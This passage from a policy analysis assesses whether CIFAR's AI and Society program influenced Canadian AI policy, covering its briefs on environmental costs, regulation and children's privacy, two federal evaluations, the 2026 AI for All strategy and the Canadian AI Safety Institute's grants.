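The life-cycle approach matters because an estimate of the final training run alone leaves out the chips, the failed experiments and everyday use. A later study, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), quantified some of these impacts, including those of the experiments before final training, which its authors believed nobody had reported before for large language models. Developing their models had a climate impact equal to burning 2.1 tanker trucks of gasoline and used as much water as an average American uses in about seven and a half years.

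Those models had at most 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They were small even for 2025, so the leading systems of 2026 probably have a much larger footprint, though it is hard to tell from these figures how much larger. Outsiders can't calculate it properly unless the developers publish their own data, so measurement is a sensible place for policy to start.

### Regulatory transformation

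Most AI rules are meant to prevent harm that AI systems might cause. In *Transformation de la réglementation à l'ère de l'IA*, Sandhu, Kolt and Hadfield (2023) called this the harms paradigm and considered it necessary but incomplete. They argued that AI can also stop existing rules from working by changing whom the government needs to regulate and which methods are effective.

Financial advice is the most convincing example. Regulators license human advisers and can punish them personally if they break the rules, but neither method works on software. If many investors also rely on the same few models, they may all buy or sell at once and destabilize the market, even if no single system is defective. A law focused on harm to individuals might not cover this risk.

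Medical devices raise a similar problem. Health Canada sorts devices into four risk classes, and the authors thought AI developers would probably count as manufacturers and so have to classify their own products. They gave wheelchairs as an example of the lowest class, but a wheelchair that uses AI to help steer, like the one in the last Machine MD case, doesn't obviously belong there.

Their solution was a questionnaire for regulators, which CIFAR's English announcement, *Policy advice for navigating regulation in the age of AI* (Sandusky, 2023), calls a Regulatory Impacts Analysis. The sample version has 15 questions. The first five are about whom a regulator oversees now and how AI will change that, and the next five are about its current methods and how AI will change them. In the last five, the regulator lists what will matter more or less, makes three to five concrete recommendations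 with a timetable, and checks whether it has the resources to carry them out. They suggested that regulators repeat the exercise regularly, perhaps every year.

To show how the questionnaire would work, they imagined the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission filling it in. The commission might realize that AI-assisted hacking gives more people a way to reach nuclear material, and that it needs better tools for monitoring cybersecurity. This is sensible, but an ordinary risk assessment would probably have found it too, so the example doesn't show that the questionnaire adds much. They did not report a trial with a real regulator, and they acknowledged that the questionnaire would achieve little in an agency with no money or a rigid culture.

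Hadfield was also a senior policy adviser to OpenAI at the time. The brief discloses this in her biography but states that the authors had no conflict of interest. Readers might reasonably disagree, because the brief urges governments to look beyond the harms of AI products. Still, the authors wanted regulators to do more and never suggested dropping safety rules.

Their concern has become more pressing since 2023, when they cited AutoGPT, an early and fairly unreliable program, as an example of an autonomous agent. Agents are now far more capable. Canada still had no meaningful legal framework for AI when the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Think Twice* compared the country with the United States, China and the European Union.

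### Children

In April 2024, Sara Grimes, Alissa Antle, Valerie Steeves and Natalie Coulter wrote the most detailed brief, which returned to the subject of the Generation AI workshops. They called the "no existing research" argument misleading because scholars had been studying children's games, apps and social media for more than two decades. They argued that policymakers could use that work without waiting for proof that AI causes a particular harm.

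The authors cited a study in which 65% of the mobile games played by children aged 3 to 5 had features designed to keep children playing, such as a character who pressures a child trying to quit. In another study, 47% of Australians aged 12 to 16 had never heard the word "algorithm" in connection with online news. The authors doubted that children of any age can give informed consent to how AI uses their data.

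They also found no scientific evidence for two popular fears, that digital games cause real-world violence and that children's relationships with AI replace human ones. But the evidence they described on relationships was mainly about robots, smart toys and voice assistants, so that finding may not hold for the chatbots children talk to now.

The authors mainly objected that Canadian law treats children's privacy as a matter of consumer protection. They wanted it to start from children's rights, including the rights to play, to get information and to be free from exploitation. The UN had confirmed in 2021 that its Convention on the Rights of the Child applies online. As a working model, they cited Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, under which designers should put the child's best interests first and not use children's data in ways known to hurt their well-being. The code allows companies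 to profile children only with protections in place.

The brief, which CIFAR published for policymakers, also has practical advice for designers. It reviews 50 studies in which children helped to develop or research AI, and describes four kinds of activity: learning about a technology, reflecting on whom it helps or harms, designing an alternative, and evaluating the result. In one project, 13- and 14-year-olds helped decide a robot's vocabulary and personality.

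This is more specific than what came out of the Generation AI workshops. The brief criticized Parliament for not amending Bill C-27 to recognize privacy as a fundamental right and make the child's best interests an enforceable standard, as the federal privacy commissioner had recommended. The bill failed, and neither recommendation was enacted. *Joint Input to Canada AI Strategy* (2025), by the British children's rights group 5Rights Foundation and its partners, built on the brief. The commissioner's office has also been developing a privacy code for children, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Canada at a crossroads*.

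### Reports with other organizations

CIFAR's publication list includes some work that isn't the program's own. *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022) came from a workshop that CIFAR held with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. The workshop brought together AI ethics experts and people who had organized machine learning conferences. Involving organizers makes sense because researchers need conferences to publish their work, so organizers can make them think about ethics without any new law.

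The list also includes *Leaps and Boundaries* (2022), on AI in science and engineering. An expert panel of the Council of Canadian Academies wrote it, so the credit belongs to the council.

### Solution Networks

CIFAR's first call for Solution Networks, in 2020, led to a project on women farm workers in India. In March 2024, CIFAR announced the first meetings of two health networks, Integrated AI for Health Imaging and AI for Diabetes Prediction & Prevention.

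The same publication list has no report on what any of the three teams built or whether it worked. It also lists no network that started later, although Solution Networks were still among CIFAR's programs in July 2026. The health teams may need more time, since testing a medical tool on patients can take years. The India project's lack of published results is harder to explain, because it came from a call more than three years older.

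## Has the program influenced Canadian AI policy?

There is little evidence that the AI and Society program changed Canadian policy. CIFAR held the meetings and published the reports, and most participants said they came across new ideas. But neither federal evaluation of the Strategy names a law, regulation or government decision that came out of the program. The evaluators didn't search thoroughly for one, so the program may have had effects that they missed.

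### What the 2022 evaluation measured

ISED evaluated its funding to CIFAR for April 2016 to March 2021, a period that includes nearly all of the program's workshops. It counted 22 events:

| Fiscal year | In Canada | Abroad | Online | Participants who met new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017-18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No figure |
| 2018-19 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 89% |
| 2019-20 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 84% |
| 2020-21 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 88% |

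CIFAR also published 21 reports in this period, mostly about AI's effects on society. One report that ISED gives as an example has almost the same title as the World Economic Forum's 2019 report on children, so the 21 may include work that CIFAR only supported.

The program beat its target of 75% of participants encountering new ideas every year, but the target was easy to meet. Most people at a two-day meeting of lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists should hear something new. The figure also doesn't measure what participants did afterwards. For example, an official could hear an unfamiliar argument and go back to the same work.

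At events for its core research programs, CIFAR asked participants whether they planned to use the new ideas in their own work, and between 78% and 94% said yes each year. Plans aren't decisions either, but they are closer to decisions, and ISED gave no such figure for AI and Society.

The rest of the evaluation adds little about the program. ISED received 219 survey replies, a response rate of 30%, with 167 from people in CIFAR's core programs and 52 from Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. It therefore did not survey workshop participants as a group. ISED also held 31 interviews, mainly with CIFAR managers and board members, ISED staff, advisory committees, universities and the national AI institutes. It warned that many interviewees ran the programs or benefited from them, so their answers may have been too positive. None of its five case studies was about AI and Society.

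In the evaluation, ISED counted 118 international policy consultations by the AI Chairs over four years, including contributions to legislation and seats on advisory bodies. Because the Chairs did this work, it isn't direct evidence that the AI and Society program influenced policy. The total was more than 20 times the target of five consultations by March 2023, which mostly shows that the target was far too low.

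ISED concluded that CIFAR as a whole had contributed to changes in public policy, but the clearest examples it gave came from fields other than AI. CIFAR's genetics program helped establish Bill S-201, which prohibits genetic discrimination. A CIFAR report on quantum policies around the world helped two federal agencies develop Canada's national quantum strategy, and people ISED interviewed called that strategy a direct outcome of discussions CIFAR had facilitated.

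*Building an AI World* was the same kind of report as the quantum one. ISED mentioned it immediately afterwards, but credited it only with giving an overview of other countries' strategies. Since the evaluators credited CIFAR with contributing to quantum policy, they apparently had nothing similar to report for AI. Timing may explain the difference. Canada still had to write its quantum strategy, but it already had an AI strategy when CIFAR began to survey those of other countries.

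ISED seems to have used the program's AI survey, at least as background, when it argued that Canada needed to keep investing in AI. It noted that 27 countries and the European Union had AI strategies by the end of January 2020, which matches the 28 strategies in the survey's second edition.

### Direct contact with officials

In January 2020, CIFAR held a roundtable and panel discussion with ISED and the US State Department on how both countries could design AI strategies that help their economies grow while limiting risks to society. ISED cited the event as an example of Canadian leadership on AI policy, but did not identify any decision that followed. It credited the event to the Strategy as a whole, not specifically to the AI and Society program.

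CIFAR also worked with the federal government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and Algora Lab, a research group at the Université de Montréal, to run public workshops where Canadians could share their views on AI. CIFAR helped the council reach interested groups and hosted round tables on national AI policy.

This was probably CIFAR's most direct way to influence government, since the council existed to give advice. But CIFAR's role was to organize the discussions, so if the council changed its advice because of what it heard, most of the credit belongs to the people who spoke. CIFAR may still have influenced the advice by choosing whom to invite and what to ask, but ISED didn't describe how CIFAR made those choices.

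The AI Futures Policy Labs also reached officials, but any effect on policy would have come through participants' later careers, which are very hard to trace.

AI Insights for Policymakers, a newer joint program of CIFAR and Mila, lets governments bring their own questions to a group of AI researchers during free "office hours". They can also submit a draft policy, and the researchers will check whether it is technically feasible, according to Mila's *AI Insights for Policymakers*. In an interview for *New program provides expert AI advice for policymakers* (Brooks, 2025), Nidhi Hegde, then a co-chair of the group, recalled a team working on children's online safety that arrived with its own research and specific questions.

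This is a better way to influence policy than publishing a brief and hoping the right person reads it, because an official who is working on a draft can change it the following week. But CIFAR runs this separately from AI and Society, and neither Mila nor Brooks gives an example of a policy that changed as a result.

### The failed AI bill and children's privacy

The failed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act is the obvious place to look for the program's influence, but the two federal evaluations don't show whether the program influenced it. ISED published the first a month before the bill appeared and did not discuss the bill in the second. ISED also didn't count how often members of Parliament, regulators or departments cited the program's reports in either evaluation.

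The program's workshops and surveys of national strategies came early enough to inform the drafting of the bill. The AI Insights briefs came out in 2023 and 2024, when the bill was already before Parliament, so they could only have affected amendments. Because the bill failed, any amendments they influenced would not have become law.

The link between one of the program's publications and a government commitment is clearest on children's privacy. The 5Rights Foundation built on the program's 2024 brief on children in a submission. The government then promised in its new national AI strategy to put a fundamental right to privacy into consumer law, as the brief had recommended, and to protect children's information from exploitation.

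The brief was probably one of many influences on the strategy. The federal privacy commissioner had already recommended the right that the brief requested, and the government received more than 11,000 submissions. The brief's other main request, an enforceable standard based on the child's best interests, is not in the strategy.

### The evaluation of the second phase

ISED's later evaluation is dated January 2025 on its cover, but that can't be right, because it covers the period up to March 31, 2025 and includes results for the full 2024-25 fiscal year. The date may be a typo for January 2026.

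The evaluation doesn't mention the AI and Society program by name. ISED's plan for the second phase has no counterpart to the first-phase goal for the program's participants. The plan's aims concern commercialization, research, collaboration, trained workers, and general economic and social benefits, and CIFAR could have closed the program and still met them all.

ISED found a growing need for the kind of work the program used to do. CIFAR was still subsidizing its international work on responsible AI, so ISED recommended that the branch in charge explore ways to give that work dedicated support.

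This recommendation is fairly weak because "explore approaches" doesn't commit anyone to spending money. It also concerns international partnerships, so any new funding wouldn't necessarily pay for more workshops or briefs on Canadian policy. But it shows that the department's own evaluators saw a gap in the second phase.

The AI Chairs again look like the more important channel to government. In a survey answered by 72 of 120 Chairs, 27% said their research had been applied in policies or programs. This figure is self-reported, and ISED did not list the policies.

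### What AI for All gives CIFAR

The government published its new strategy, AI for All, on June 4, 2026. The full document, ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), has six pillars, which range from protecting Canadians to building domestic computing capacity and helping Canadian AI companies grow.

CIFAR's main role is still to fund researchers. The government plans to expand the Chairs program from 130 people to nearly 200, but gives no separate sum for CIFAR. It also promises $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, without saying how much would go to CIFAR's research.

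AI and Society does not appear in the strategy. The government assigned an existing measurement program at Statistics Canada to track AI's effects on society, jobs and the economy and use the results to guide policy. To show that Canada has led on AI governance before, the government cited the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI and the Global Partnership on AI, but none of CIFAR's workshops or reports.

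Several commitments overlap with the program's subjects:

- **Indigenous AI.** The government promises to support Indigenous self-determination over how people build and use AI in Indigenous contexts. This is close to the Honolulu group's guidelines, but the existing efforts it names are language programs at Canadian Heritage, the National Research Council and Mila.
- **Health data.** It will spend $100 million on linking standardized health datasets and another $100 million on expanding VITAL, a platform that connects hospital data across provinces. CIFAR's 2023 brief dealt with the same problem, but the strategy doesn't mention the technique it examined, federated learning.
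- **Energy.** The government wants to pair new data centres with clean power and strong environmental standards. It does not propose to make AI developers publish the environmental costs of their models.

Overlap like this is poor evidence of influence because many other groups had been working on these subjects. A missing citation isn't strong evidence against influence either, since governments rarely footnote their strategies. Still, the document names dozens of companies, institutes and programs, including a grain farm in Saskatchewan. If its writers had considered AI and Society important, they would probably have mentioned it.

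CIFAR didn't claim any credit for the AI and Society program either. In its *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026), Stephen Toope welcomed the larger Chairs program and called the Chairs "the cornerstone of our national edge". He used CIFAR's safety research as the example of its work on responsible AI.

### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with $50 million. The institute has two research streams, according to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The government directs the projects in one. In the other, CIFAR funds researchers to pursue their own questions. CIFAR received $27 million for this, more than half of the institute's initial funding.

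Davidson (2026) reported in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* that CIFAR awarded $2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. Ten projects received one-year grants of $100,000 each. The other two, both Solution Networks, received $700,000 each over two years. One is developing ways to protect courts from AI-generated evidence, and the other is working on AI systems' bias against some dialects.

In February 2026, CIFAR added four projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as part of an international effort led by the UK AI Security Institute (CIFAR, 2026). A month later, it added eight projects that approach safety through the social sciences and humanities, which Davidson (2026) described in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*.

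This work has some links to AI and Society. Solution Networks began as part of the older program, and the International Development Research Centre, CIFAR's partner in the first call for these networks, is also helping to fund the one on dialects (CIFAR, 2025). Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2023 brief on regulation, received one of the first safety grants. That project uses debates between AI agents to test and improve how they reason about social norms, according to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025). CIFAR filed that article under "AI and Society" on its website.

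The safety program took a format, a partner and at least one researcher from the AI and Society program, but it is less clear that it used any of the earlier program's findings. Neither Davidson's review of the safety program's first year nor Brooks's account of its first grants mentions the earlier workshops or briefs. The two programs share some subjects, including disinformation and discrimination, but a safety program would very likely have covered those anyway.

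The safety program also leaves out a topic the older program covered. Its co-directors said it would focus at first on known and emerging risks and would not fund research on environmental impacts (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). CIFAR had published a brief on the environmental impacts of language models less than two years earlier.

AI and Society mainly funded discussions and advice to policymakers, while the safety program mainly funds research and tools. One safety project, for example, is building a system to help civil society groups detect foreign disinformation. That could be more useful than another workshop report, but someone still has to turn the research into rules.

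### Can CIFAR study a strategy that it runs?

CIFAR runs much of the Strategy and depends on federal money, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing the government or questioning AI investment. It also lobbies for the Strategy's budget. Before AI for All came out, CIFAR and the three institutes warned the government that funding for the Chairs would expire after March 31, 2026, according to the Saskatchewan news site paNOW. They argued that Canada would lose a way to recruit talent amid fierce international competition.

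The government then decided to expand the Chairs program. CIFAR may therefore have influenced AI policy far more by advocating for research funding than through AI and Society. But the government had its own reasons to keep researchers in Canada, so it is hard to know how much the warning mattered.

CIFAR would find it awkward to publish a report arguing that the Chairs' money would do more good at a regulator. The best reply is that outside academics write most of the program's publications and are sometimes blunt. The brief on children, for example, openly criticized Parliament. CIFAR's closeness to government may also get its experts into meetings that would be closed to a hostile watchdog. These points defend the individual briefs reasonably well, but they are less convincing about the choice of subjects, because CIFAR chose them.

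ISED has a similar conflict of interest, since its own audit and evaluation branch wrote both evaluations of spending that the department oversees. The branch did report problems, including delays of up to two years in a computing project and double-counting in CIFAR's publication data. But an outside evaluator might have asked why the second evaluation no longer covered the AI and Society program.

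### Experts and the people affected

University researchers led most of the workshops, and the newer advice program relies even more on experts. According to Mila's biographies, all 12 members of the AI Insights for Policymakers group hold university posts. Ten work in computing or engineering, and the other two work in law or media studies.

This makes sense if a department needs to know whether a privacy tool works, but less sense if it is deciding whether the government should use the tool at all. A tenant whom an algorithm has wrongly rejected, or a patient whose records have leaked, knows things about the system that its designers may not.

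CIFAR can partly answer this criticism, since most participants in Honolulu were Indigenous and the workshops with the Advisory Council were for the general public. But these were separate events, and there is no sign that CIFAR routinely required affected people to be included.

The government's consultation on AI for All, which ran for just 30 days in October 2025, raised the same issue on a larger scale. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* reports that 35% of the input came from technology and cybersecurity, 15% from arts and entertainment, 12% from academia and 10% from health care. Separately, 28 members of an expert task force submitted 32 reports.

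A month gives a community group with no policy staff little time to respond, while a large company can assign someone to the job immediately. The government replies that it heard from more than 11,000 people, including Indigenous leaders, labour organizations and environmental groups, but that total doesn't show whose advice it followed when they disagreed.

### Research money and regulation

Canada has funded AI research generously since 2017, but its one attempt at a general AI law failed. The new strategy, AI for All, continues this pattern to some extent. The government promises $700 million for computing power for smaller businesses and $500 million for a fund to help technology companies grow, compared with $50 million for the Safety Institute. It also promises new privacy and online safety laws and a certification program for trustworthy AI products, but the strategy's listed actions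 don't include a general AI law.

These sums make the imbalance look larger than it is, because data centres are expensive and writing laws costs little, though enforcing them takes trained staff and a budget. It would also be unfair to blame CIFAR, which can't pass legislation and devoted only about 3% of its Strategy spending to AI and Society in 2024-25.
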